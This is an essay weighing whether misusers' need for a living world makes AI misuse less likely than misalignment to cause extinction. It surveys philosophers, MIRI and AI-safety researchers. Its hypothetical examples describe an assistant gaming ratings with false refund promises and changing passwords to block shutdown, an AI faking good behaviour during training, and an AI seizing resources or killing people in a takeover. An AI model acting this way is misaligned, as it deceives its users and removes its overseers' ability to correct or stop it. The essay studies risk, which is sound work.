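# Do human motives limit the damage from AI misuse?

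## Misuse, loss of control and extinction: the terms of the question

Artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to a catastrophe if people direct it to help them do harm, or if it pursues goals that nobody meant it to have. Some writers on AI risk think the second danger is much more likely to cause human extinction, partly because of the motives involved. People who misuse AI usually want money, power, victory or revenge. They have to be alive to enjoy any of these, and most of these goals require other people to be alive too. An AI with unintended goals might not need anyone to be alive. The *self-interest argument* is the claim that misusers need a living world for their own ends and so will stop short of causing extinction.

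Anyone dividing effort between safeguards must decide how far to trust the claim that human motives limit the damage from AI misuse. Someone who trusts it fully will worry more about keeping AI under control than about keeping it out of the wrong hands. By the end, readers should be able to judge which people the argument covers and how large a disaster it rules out, and use that judgement to estimate a rough probability and choose safeguards. This section defines the key terms first because writers use several of them in more than one sense, and the argument looks stronger or weaker depending on the sense.

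### Misuse, misalignment and obedience

*Misuse* is harm that a person or group causes by directing an AI that follows their instructions. For example, a fraudster misuses a chatbot by having it write a convincing fake letter from a pensioner's bank. The chatbot works properly, and the harm comes from how the fraudster uses it.

*Misalignment* means that an AI has goals its makers and users did not intend. For example, a shop might train a customer-service assistant to earn high ratings, hoping for satisfied customers, but the assistant ends up pursuing ratings alone. It promises refunds that the shop will never pay, because people who expect a refund leave five stars.

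*Loss of control* means that an AI acts on its own goals in ways people can no longer stop or correct. If the shop's owner tries to switch the assistant off and finds that it has changed the passwords, the owner has lost control of it. Misalignment doesn't always lead to loss of control, because an owner who notices the false promises in time can retrain or replace the assistant. A real case of AI agents acting beyond their operators' intentions came in August 2026 from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which saw autonomous and deceptive behaviour that nobody had specifically prompted during one of its own cyber tests.

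An *obedient AI* reliably carries out its user's intentions, whatever they are. If a user asks for the cheapest train to a wedding, it picks the cheapest one that arrives before the ceremony, because that is what the user meant. It would just as reliably help a stalker work out from holiday photographs where a former partner now lives.

An AI with no goals except its user's has no unintended goals to act on, so perfectly reliable obedience eliminates misalignment by definition, along with the kind of loss of control that results from it. It doesn't prevent misuse, because fraudsters and stalkers intend the harm that the AI helps them do. More reliable obedience might even make misuse worse, since an assistant that misreads instructions or wanders off task spoils criminal plans as well as honest ones.

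Companies deliberately make the AI they sell to the public disobey some users. They train models to refuse some requests and add filters that block others. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one such arrangement, in which Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. What a model can do is therefore a separate question from what it will do for a given stranger, though people often mistake claims about one for claims about the other.

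### Three levels of damage

In a *mass-casualty* event, thousands or millions of people die, but states, trade and food supplies keep working in most of the world. In a *collapse of civilisation*, those systems fail everywhere, and the survivors live without them for a long time. *Extinction* is the death of every human being. A collapse that killed 99 per cent of today's roughly eight billion people would still be far from extinction, because about eighty million would remain, close to the population of Germany.

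*Existential catastrophe* covers extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as unending tyranny. A collapse would not count if humanity recovered from it after a few centuries, however many people had died.

An argument about motive can hold for extinction but fail for mass casualties or the collapse of civilisation. In *Who would destroy the world?*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2016) points out that the Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity, and that the Islamic State could not rule the Middle East after destroying its enemies and everything else with weapons of total destruction. Both observations seem right, but neither is a reason to expect such groups to avoid mass casualties, since killing people was part of how each pursued its goal. Ted Kaczynski, the American who sent mail bombs as part of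 his war on industrial society, is a harder case because, as Torres reads him, he wanted civilisation to collapse but did not want humans to die out. His need for survivors is a fair reason to expect him to stop short of causing extinction, but not to expect him to stop short of causing collapse.

The means available to attackers can limit the damage from AI misuse, as can their motives. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that even the most damaging cyberattack on a whole society would not come near extinction. But it adds that a cyberattack might give someone access to nuclear or biological weapons, which would then be the source of the danger. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reports that AI developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical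 terror attack as a credible concern. Such an attack could be terrible and still leave nearly all of humanity alive, so agreement that it is credible does not settle whether AI misuse could cause extinction.

Some authors also draw the line between levels elsewhere. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) use "omnicide" for events that kill all or almost all humans. A disaster with eighty million survivors would presumably qualify. An estimate of the probability of omnicide in this sense would therefore overstate the probability of extinction, perhaps by a lot.

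### Agents and tools

Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, builds a framework on the fact that a weapon does nothing until somebody uses it. A tool is any technology that serves someone's ends, and an agent is anything that can choose its own actions, whatever it is made of. A man-made technological disaster requires both, a combination Torres calls an "agent-tool coupling". Torres complained that researchers had studied dangerous technologies in detail but lumped the people who might use them under labels such as "terrorists" and "rogue states".

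In a thought experiment, World X contains many technologies that could each wipe out the species living there, but its inhabitants are gentle and almost never violent. World Y contains only one such technology, but its inhabitants are warlike. Torres thinks World Y is clearly more likely to destroy itself, despite having fewer dangerous technologies. The example works because everyone within each world has the same character. Real populations are mixed, and how much a few exceptions matter depends on how many people can get hold of the technologies.

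The definition of an agent also distinguishes AI misuse from loss of control. When a fraudster uses a chatbot, the fraudster is the agent and the chatbot is a tool. Torres classes an AI as an agent once it has at least human-level intelligence and makes its own decisions in pursuit of its own goals, though it would still need tools such as weapons to do its damage. Misuse and loss of control can therefore involve the same pathogen or missile, with a human deciding in the first case and an AI in the second. The self-interest argument is about the human agents, so it is no reason to think the tools are less dangerous.

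Torres also distinguishes terror, where an agent means to cause the catastrophe, from error, where the agent causes it by accident, and illustrates error with a calculation. In a hypothetical world of ten billion people, only 500 can press a button that would destroy everything, and each of them has a 1 per cent chance of pressing it by mistake in any decade. The chance that all 500 avoid the mistake is 0.99 multiplied by itself 500 times, or about 0.7 per cent. The chance of disaster within ten years is therefore more than 99 per cent, even though none of the 500 wants it. Torres invented the figures and treats each person's mistakes as independent of everyone else's. Still, the calculation shows that a person's wish to go on living bears far more directly on terror than on error.

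### Four aims

People who do mean to cause a catastrophe want different catastrophes. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, lists four possible goals: killing a large portion of humanity, destroying civilisation, triggering worldwide violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. Someone can hold more than one of them, but many dangerous people have only one as their ultimate goal. Matching the aims to the three levels of damage gives roughly this:

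| Aim | Damage the attacker wants | Who is left if it succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kill a large share of humanity | Mass casualties on an enormous scale | Everyone else, often including the attacker's own group |
| Destroy civilisation | Collapse | People living without modern states and industry |
| Start an apocalyptic war | Anything from mass casualties upwards, depending on the war | Usually the side the attacker favours |
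| Cause extinction | Extinction | Nobody |

Only the last row requires the attacker to be *omnicidal*, that is, to seek the death of all humans. Torres adds that a person who seeks extinction must also be suicidal, in the sense of placing no value on being alive afterwards. But a suicidal attacker need not be omnicidal. A suicide bomber who dies so that a nation or a faith may prosper wants a great many people to survive.

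Torres treats aims and motives as largely independent. Among people who are violent on behalf of nature, Kaczynski wanted collapse, whereas Torres expects that some future ecological terrorists will see human extinction as the only way to save the biosphere. Similar motives can therefore lead to different rows of the table, and very different motives can lead to the same row. A negative utilitarian, who believes that morality is entirely about reducing suffering, might favour extinction out of something like compassion, because nobody can suffer if nobody exists. Someone else might favour it out of hatred. Knowing someone's motive therefore does not reveal how much they want to destroy, which is what matters for the self-interest argument.

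The four aims leave out people who cause a catastrophe without wanting one. Torres acknowledges this gap by taking up an idea from the risk researcher Luke Kemp, which starts from the question of who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe had happened. A government that risked war to win a dispute might be the most responsible, yet it would not appear in the table. The table therefore needs a fifth entry, "no catastrophic aim".

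Critch and Tsimerman classify hypothetical AI-driven omnicides by whether there was any intent to kill and, if so, whether it lay with a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself. They define "intentional" broadly, to include cases where someone meant to kill only some people but nearly everyone died. In one of their invented scenarios, a robotics company at war with governments secures a vaccine for its own staff and then releases a deadly disease. It also hopes to use the vaccine as a bargaining chip, but the bargaining fails and most of humanity dies. The company had wanted to survive and had planned for it. The scenario is fictional, so it isn't evidence of how likely such an event is, but it illustrates a kind of case that the fourth aim alone would miss.

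### What AI can do for an attacker, as of December 2026

With their safeguards off, the strongest AI models can now break into a well-defended simulated company network without human help. They can also give meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wants to reproduce a known biological weapon, though their developers say they cannot yet replace the rare experts needed to create a new one. The evidence is more direct for hacking than for biology.

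The main source on hacking is AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. Zero Energy is a simulated corporate network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both models, made by the American company OpenAI, took control of their target in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. As recently as April, AISI had reported the first success by any model against a small and weakly defended network. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, which almost anyone could afford. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, relays AISI's caveats: no human defenders were watching, some standard protections were off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had planned. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human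 attacker.

*Uplift* is how much AI help increases a person's chance of causing harm. Researchers measure it by comparing people who have an AI with similar people who do not. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices computer-based biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Novices with access to AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four task sets that allowed a comparison. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

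*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which the research group Active Site gave 153 novices hands-on laboratory tasks over eight weeks, with either AI models or the internet alone. Overall success rates did not differ significantly. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice, which explained part of the result. They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The original null result is therefore weak evidence about current systems, although some commentators took it as proof that no chatbot can make up for a lack of practical skill. These findings do not show how a repeat of the trial would turn out.

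The developers' assessments are consistent with this. The judgement above about known and novel weapons comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September. Anthropic holds that judgement "with some uncertainty", and it released a stronger version of the model in November.

In Torres's terms, all of this concerns the tool. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want and highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Attacks so far fit that description. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency has seen AI-assisted attacks climb since September, and that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new.

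Much less information is available about the agents. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported the development of biological weapons. In its September report, Anthropic flagged five instances of biological work with potential weapons applications, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026), and did not claim that any of the users intended harm.

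## The self-interest argument, premise by premise

Researchers know little about the people who might try to misuse AI, so the self-interest argument starts from what people in general want. At its strongest it has six premises, and evidence could count for or against each of them:

1. Misusers' aims need other people alive. A thief wants money that shops will accept, and a conqueror wants subjects.
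2. The exceptions are too few or too weak to matter. Some people may want everyone dead, but they will not have the means.
3. People who want to survive will not accept a serious risk of general destruction, even for a large prize.
4. The harm done stays close to the harm intended. An attack on one city does not end up killing the whole world.
5. Harm short of extinction is much less bad than extinction.
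6. A misaligned AI has no such limits. It may have no use for living people, and some researchers think it would have reasons to get rid of them.

### What follows if the premises hold

People who misuse AI could cause extinction on purpose, by knowingly risking it to gain something else, or by mistake. Premises 1 and 2 are reasons to think nobody will succeed in causing it on purpose. Premise 3 rules out knowingly risking it, and premise 4 rules out causing it by mistake. If all four hold, misuse is very unlikely to cause extinction.

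With premise 6 added, it follows that misalignment is more likely than misuse to end humanity. Strictly, this also assumes that powerful misaligned AIs are reasonably likely to exist, since an AI that would kill everyone does no harm if nobody builds it. Combined with premise 5, the conclusion supports giving priority to keeping AI under control.

| If only this premise fails | What is left of the argument |
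| --- | --- |
| 1. Misusers' aims need other people alive | Many misusers might be willing to end the world, so safety depends on their lacking the means |
| 2. The exceptions are too few or too weak to matter | Reassurance about ordinary criminals, companies and governments, but not about the exceptions |
| 3. People who want to survive will not accept a serious risk of general destruction | Nobody succeeds in causing extinction on purpose, but people may gamble with it to win something else |
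| 4. The harm done stays close to the harm intended | People have a reason to be careful, but they may still cause extinction by mistake |
| 5. Harm short of extinction is much less bad | Misuse is still unlikely to cause extinction, but preventing it may deserve as much effort as preventing misalignment |
| 6. A misaligned AI has no such limits | Misuse is still unlikely to cause extinction, but the same may be true of misalignment |

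A critic therefore needs to refute only one of the first four premises to show that misuse could cause extinction, but this would not show that anyone is likely to cause it.

How hard it is to kill everyone also matters, especially for premise 4. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that it would be very hard. According to The Sociable's summary, RAND's study of possible routes found that an AI could not cause extinction by heating the planet unless extinction was its objective. If most routes require that objective, accidents will probably stop short of extinction, and people's motives matter a great deal. But RAND could not rule out extinction from an engineered disease, and a disease can keep spreading after the person who released it changes their mind.

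### Who makes the argument

Most writers state only one or two of the six premises, in passing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes misalignment as a more prominent concern than misuse in the literature on extinction, which may be why the motives of misusers often get only a sentence.

The computer scientists Cohen and Hutter come close to stating premise 1 in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that an AI trained to imitate people would probably not take control of humanity and then let it die out. No human has ever gained total control, they say, and "very few humans would accept human extinction" if they did, so a good imitation of a human would not accept it either. In comments on a forum post about the paper, one reader adds that people seek power partly because they want praise, and extinction would leave nobody to praise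 them. Another commenter, Matthew, also expects that most people would not want extinction, but thinks the historical evidence is weaker than it looks. He argues that nobody has controlled all of humanity because nobody has been able to, so we have "zero data" on what such a person would do. This seems right, and it means the argument relies on what people want in ordinary life, where nobody has anything like that much power.

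Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about the founding of OpenAI, relies mainly on premises 5 and 6. Alexander jokes that if a "Dr. Evil" used superintelligent AI, we should "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because any human control over such a system would be more than we have a right to expect. He argues that even a company secretly taking over the world "doesn't even weigh on the same scale" as the probable destruction of the human race, so his argument does not require Dr. Evil to be harmless. Yet he concedes that if AI could overtake the US military very quickly and still behave as its users wished, "we actually do have to worry about Dr. Evil".

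The same essay quotes a version of premise 2 from Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders. He said that most humans are good and that their "collective force" can contain the bad ones, and he expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. On this view, bad actors are too weak to matter because everyone else has AI too. Whether that works depends on the weapon, because well-meaning AIs may be able to repair a computer network after an attack but cannot bring back people who died before anyone noticed an outbreak.

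Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, applies the idea to governments in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He gives a reason to hope that rival countries might agree on limits to biological weapons: "Even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks." This is plausible, because a dictator has a country to lose. But the remark is about attacks by terrorists, and a dictator who fears those may still want a terrible weapon to threaten others with. Amodei does not conclude that dictators are safe users of AI, and he worries more about powerful groups using it to seize power than about small groups using it to destroy.

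*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* considers the similar argument that a government would not want to use a contagious weapon that might infect its own people. The author does not find this very reassuring, because the Soviet Union worked on genetically engineered smallpox anyway. The author roughly guesses that more than 80 per cent of the risk from state weapons programmes comes from accidental or unauthorised release. Someone who accepts that guess can believe premise 1 about governments and still worry about them, because the danger lies in premise 4.

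Other writers take a similar view of motives and reach the opposite conclusion. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that the greatest risks of technology have come from people using it to gain power and wealth, and that a focus on rogue AI could make those risks worse. Greed makes someone less likely to destroy the world but more likely to do a lot of other harm. The philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, likewise describe catastrophic misuse mainly as domination, with a few people using an obedient AI to subjugate everyone else. That fits premise 1, since rulers need people to rule. But they still consider domination a catastrophe comparable to an AI takeover, which makes premise 5 look weak.

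A war also doesn't require anyone to want extinction. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Samuel Martin ranks war as a bigger threat than lasting totalitarianism, which he rates as less plausible, or a gradual breakdown of society, which he rates as more plausible but less severe. Martin says the scores are first impressions, so they are more useful as a list of things to check than as evidence of how likely each outcome is. They are still a reason to examine premise 3, because states can start a war even if neither side wants it to end in general destruction.

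### The gap between "most" and "every"

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) has an imaginary sceptic say that "most people don't want to blow up the world", so watching the few who might should be enough. David Manheim, who runs a research group on long-term risks, said in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* in early 2026 that "most people don't want to do terrorism". Both statements are surely true, but they describe most people rather than everyone.

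The claim that most misusers need a living world is enough to predict what a typical misuser will do, but it does not rule out extinction from misuse, because one misuser with the means could cause it alone. Airports search every passenger for the same reason. Nearly all passengers want to land safely, but a single hijacker can bring down a plane. To rule out extinction from misuse, the claim has to be true of every misuser who has the means to cause it.

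Premise 2 is supposed to close this gap. The exceptions might be so rare that none of them ever gets hold of a sufficiently powerful weapon, or they might get hold of one and fail to use it effectively. The philosopher Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that however self-defeating an action is, "some residual fraction of humans" would choose to take it. He calls people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them "the apocalyptic residual". He infers that such people exist from how varied human characters and circumstances are, so his argument doesn't establish how many there are. Some of them might also, like Kaczynski, want survivors.

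The restraint of today's biologists is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence about future attackers. Transformer points out that American universities award almost 10,000 doctorates a year in biology and biomedicine, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Amodei suggests that ability and the motive to kill may rarely go together, because someone with the skill to release a plague probably has years of training, a promising career and a lot to lose. An AI that supplies the skill could change this, because an angry person who would never have finished a biology degree would no longer need one. Jeff Kaufman argues in *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* that as an attack requires less knowledge, talent and resources, different people will start to try.

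Amodei also raises an objection to this worry. Even with good AI help, a biological attack might take months, and many disturbed people lack the patience for that. It might also infect the attacker, and it doesn't suit the military fantasies that attract many violent people. Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection", since motives can change and a rare one "only has to materialize once". That reply is strong for the attacks Amodei is discussing, which kill millions, but weaker for extinction, because the one attacker would also have to succeed completely while the world tried to stop the disease.

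The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar point against Toby Ord, who has written that people who want global destruction are "mercifully rare. But they exist." Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, disputes Ord's main example, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and adds that proving a group's motive would not show that new technology will give it the means. Finding a few omnicidal people therefore doesn't refute premise 2 unless some of them are also likely to become capable enough. A later section works out how rare they would need to be.

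Some forum discussions defend premise 2 with an argument about timing. The developers of the most advanced AI will have it before almost anyone else. By the time one of the rare exceptions gets an AI strong enough to help end the world, somebody else may already have one strong enough to end it without human direction. If so, loss of control is the earlier danger. But this depends on the wait between the AI that can help end the world and the AI that can do it alone being shorter than the developers' lead. If the wait lasted twenty years, the exceptions would have plenty of time to act.

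Supporters of the argument can also point out that leaders of nuclear-armed states could have killed a large share of humanity on most days since the middle of the Cold War, and none did. Nielsen notes that researchers disagree about whether a full nuclear war could kill everyone, but the leaders' restraint is still good evidence for premise 1, at least for heads of government. It is much weaker evidence for premise 2. These leaders are a small group who rose through political systems, had countries of their own to lose, and needed other people to carry out their orders. An obedient AI could give comparable power to someone who differs from them in all these ways. The record also shows only what leaders chose to do, not how close they came to disaster in a crisis.

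### A worked example: extorting a hospital system

Suppose a gang of twelve uses an obedient AI to take over the computers of twenty hospitals, and locks the patient records until the hospitals pay $10 million.

Premise 1 holds as far as extinction is concerned. Money is worth having only if there are people to sell things, and the hospitals must keep running well enough to pay. But the gang doesn't need any particular patient to live. Someone may die in an ambulance diverted to a more distant hospital, and the gang will still get its money.

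Suppose one member blames the hospitals for a relative's death and would rather destroy the records than unlock them. The other eleven want the money, but that doesn't protect the records, because anyone with the passwords can destroy them alone. Premise 2 therefore fails for the twenty hospitals. It still holds for extinction, because the angry member doesn't want everyone dead and couldn't kill everyone with hospital computers.

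Premise 3 hardly applies here. The gang is risking other people's lives and its own freedom, but not its own survival. Its willingness to take those risks is only weak evidence of how it would behave if a mistake could also kill its own members.

Premise 4 looks weaker. The attack could spread through shared software to hospitals the gang didn't target, perhaps including one where a member's mother is having surgery. Whatever the gang intended, the damage would still fall far short of extinction, because a cyberattack of this kind cannot kill everyone.

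Premise 5 is true here, because forty deaths would be far less bad than eight billion. But it only compares how bad the two outcomes are, which isn't enough to set a budget. A health minister should still spend money on preventing such attacks, because they are much more likely than the end of the world and the minister may know how to stop them.

We can test premise 6 by supposing that a misaligned AI takes over the same computers because it wants their processing power. It has no use for $10 million and no interest in the patients, so the hospitals have nothing to offer it. That makes it harder to bargain with than the gang. But the AI wouldn't necessarily kill anyone outside the hospitals, because the twenty hospitals' computers might be enough to achieve its goal.

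The argument correctly concludes that this gang won't end humanity, but the gang couldn't do so if it tried, so the example barely tests whether motive would hold it back. In a harder version, the same twelve people have a contagious disease that could kill everyone, and they threaten to release it unless a government pays. Ord, in a passage that Thorstad quotes, raises the possibility that a group could build such a weapon for extortion. The gang still wants money and needs somewhere to spend it, so premise 1 is as true as before. However, the threat works only if the government believes the gang might carry it out, and the gang may take real risks to seem serious. The disease could also leak, or the member with the grudge could release it. Humanity's survival now depends on premises 2, 3 and 4.

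## Whether a misaligned AI's goals are less limited than a person's

A gang that threatens to spread a disease unless it is paid a ransom still needs a world where it can spend the money. Premise 6 is that a misaligned AI would have no such need. The argument for it combines two ideas from *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012).

### How people could die without malice

The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, which is useful whatever the end is. A very intelligent AI could therefore care about nothing except calculating the digits of pi. Nearly all people want food, safety and company because they have similar brains and a shared evolutionary history, but an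 AI need not want any of these.

This claim is about which minds are possible. Bostrom says it doesn't cover how easily anyone could give an AI a particular goal, although he suspects that a simple goal like calculating pi would be easier to instil than a humane one.

*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that a few things help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different goals have reason to pursue them. Bostrom's list includes staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, and acquiring better technology and more resources. Even an AI with a modest goal might keep acquiring resources. If it wanted exactly 32 paperclips, it could make them and then use ever more resources to check that it had counted correctly, as long as checking didn't interfere with anything else it cared about.

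Suppose a very powerful AI has the goal of computing digits of pi. More computers would let it compute more digits, and computers need land and electricity that people also use. People might switch the AI off, or build a rival AI that would use the same electricity for something else. If the AI can easily take the resources and remove the threat, it can compute more digits by doing so, even if it doesn't hate anyone. A human who tried the same thing would run out of food along with everyone else.

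Bostrom qualifies his argument by saying that an AI without an easy way to gather resources may not find it worth the effort, and that having equally powerful rivals changes the reasoning in ways nobody fully understands.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think something like this will happen by default. They argue this in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's *The Problem*, a shorter statement of the institute's case from the same year, sets out the steps.

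Companies want AI that can carry out long projects, which requires it to keep working towards its objective when something gets in the way. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which plays relentlessly to win without feeling anything about it. An AI with that kind of persistence would treat people who interfere as obstacles.

MIRI argues that developers can't reliably choose an AI's goals, because they train it on how it behaves and have no way to check which goals produce that behaviour. The institute compares this to evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who had many descendants, but humans developed rough substitutes for that goal, such as a taste for sugar and fat, which served them well until they invented junk food.

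An AI far more capable than people, with goals that don't include them, could kill everyone in three ways. It could use up what people need to live. It could kill them because they might build a competing AI. Or its factories could make the planet uninhabitable through waste and heat, although RAND's researchers doubted that heating the planet could cause extinction by accident. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that "we tend to die as a side effect". MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at more than 90 per cent if governments don't respond aggressively soon.

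MIRI disputes the idea that an AI would keep people around to trade with, as a conqueror keeps taxpayers. It points out that people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars. The remaining horses are kept mostly because some people like them.

### Does useful power mean catastrophic power?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this establishes much. Money would also help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no chance of getting caught, because other things matter too. An argument from instrumental convergence to catastrophe has to show that AIs will probably pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. An AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it.

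Some researchers have tried to prove the stronger claim mathematically. Thorstad examines the best-known attempt, a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They define the power of a position as the best an agent could go on to achieve from there, averaged over all the rewards it might have. They show that positions with more options have more power under most ways of assigning the rewards.

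A simple example shows how the counting works. An agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two places and settle in whichever it prefers. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, and a place in the room gets it in the other four. So "most" possible agents stay switched on.

Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the rewards it has, and that we learn little about what training will produce by counting the other ways to shuffle them. Suppose we replace shutdown with a harmless dreamland containing ten places, where the agent can count sheep but never leave. There are now twelve places, and the best one lies in dreamland in five-sixths of the shufflings. By the same reasoning, most AIs would choose to count sheep for ever. If they would, the danger has an easy fix. If they wouldn't, because a clever agent would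 see that all the sheep-counting places are much alike, then counting shufflings wasn't a good way to predict whether an AI would avoid shutdown either. This seems to me a serious problem for the theorem as evidence about real AIs, though MIRI's forecast doesn't depend on the theorem.

Thorstad also offers an anecdote in which OpenAI's GPT-4o was asked whether it would give every living person a tumour to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that language models understand what people mean by "cure cancer", but much weaker evidence about what a model would do if it had the power to carry out the plan. As MIRI points out, an AI can pass an ethics test without having the values being tested.

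### What it would cost to spare everyone

Even an AI that took over might leave people alive. Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) argues that an AI with no concern for people at all would kill them, because the living world contains energy it can use and because people might build a second superintelligence. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that it matters how much the AI would gain. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth, and that keeping the Earth habitable would delay its expansion by about a month.

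Keeping people alive would take so small a share of an AI's resources that a very slight preference for doing so would be enough to save them. Humanity would spend a trillionth of its resources, about $100 a year, on almost anything, including the fair treatment of fictional characters. But a slight preference for having people dead would also be enough to get them killed, so the small share doesn't by itself settle whether they would survive. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50 per cent.

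Two of his reasons for expecting those deaths resemble human motives. To win a war against another AI, an AI might seize what people need, and a fairly weak AI might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out the threat. Human leaders do both. (His other reason is that an AI may want something besides resources, such as to turn the Earth into a data centre.) If he is right, the deadliest misaligned AI could be one in a desperate contest, and it would differ from a human leader in what it could destroy without serious harm to itself.

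Soares answered that the post was only about an AI with no concern for people, and that getting an AI to care even slightly is almost as hard as aligning it fully. *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the book's online supplement, adds that an AI's caring slightly could go wrong in many ways. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might first change it, as people might remove mosquitoes from nature. An AI might also decide that all animals count about equally and build a paradise for nematode worms.

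These are good reasons to expect a bad future, but several are weaker reasons to expect extinction, since a humanity that has been edited or confined to a small enclosure is still alive in some sense. Soares says an "optimized" imitation of humanity wouldn't count as sparing us, so part of the disagreement is about what survival means.

Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, estimated that a misaligned AI that took over would have a 50 per cent chance of killing more than 99 per cent of people, and in that case a two-thirds chance of killing everyone. Together these odds, which he called extremely rough, imply a one-in-three chance of extinction after a takeover. He later lowered the 50 per cent to about 20, which reduces the chance of extinction to roughly 13 per cent if the two-thirds still applies. Greenblatt takes the danger seriously, but on these estimates he considers extinction far from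 certain if humans lose control. A takeover that left survivors with no say in their future would still be an existential catastrophe, and his estimates don't address whether a human dictator would treat survivors any better.

### Goals learned from people

The orthogonality thesis concerns all possible minds, but companies train their AIs on an enormous amount of human writing. *Will artificial superintelligence kill us?* reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has therefore asked about a "practical" orthogonality thesis, which concerns the values this kind of training is likely to produce.

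*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) argues that a misaligned AI's goals could be close to ours. People differ in their values, so there must be a range of values that most of us could live with, and an AI with values in that range would be no worse than being ruled by other people. Yudkowsky had argued that value is "fragile", because a future designed by something with every human value except a dislike of boredom might be the same day repeated forever. Grace replies that leaving out a whole value is like drawing a face without a nose, which a child drawing from memory might do but programs that learn from thousands of photographs almost never do.

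The comparison helps most if training instils the values it appears to. Grace makes an exception for an AI that has a quite different goal, understands that it is in training, and behaves well until it is free. Such an AI's goal could be almost anything. Pictures of faces can't settle whether training produces such an AI, which is probably the most important open question about premise 6.

Grace also notes that taking over the world is worthwhile only for an agent with long-term goals. Someone who cares only about winning their current chess game has no reason to acquire wealth.

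Human writing is full of conquest and revenge as well as kindness, so an AI that learned its goals from us might learn to want conquest and revenge too. That would be bad in general, but it would weaken premise 6, because an AI that wanted to rule people would have a use for them.

### Rivals and institutions

People with opposed goals mostly manage to live in the same country. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, expects AIs smarter than us to largely work within existing institutions, as genetically engineered people probably would, instead of overthrowing them. The philosopher Will MacAskill, in an interview with Wiblin, suggests encouraging this by training AIs to dislike risk, paying them, and enabling people to sign contracts with them that both sides can trust.

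In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that we could survive a hostile superintelligence if well-behaved ones had far more resources. He gives the example of North Korea, whose present arsenal might have been enough to rule the world two hundred years ago, but which is now a poor outcast because other countries are much stronger. One commenter objected that the defenders would have to cope with every dangerous new technology in turn, perhaps a century's worth in five years, and that a single failure might be catastrophic. Another doubted that AIs would differ so much from one another, since a powerful one can copy itself and a flaw in training may affect them all.

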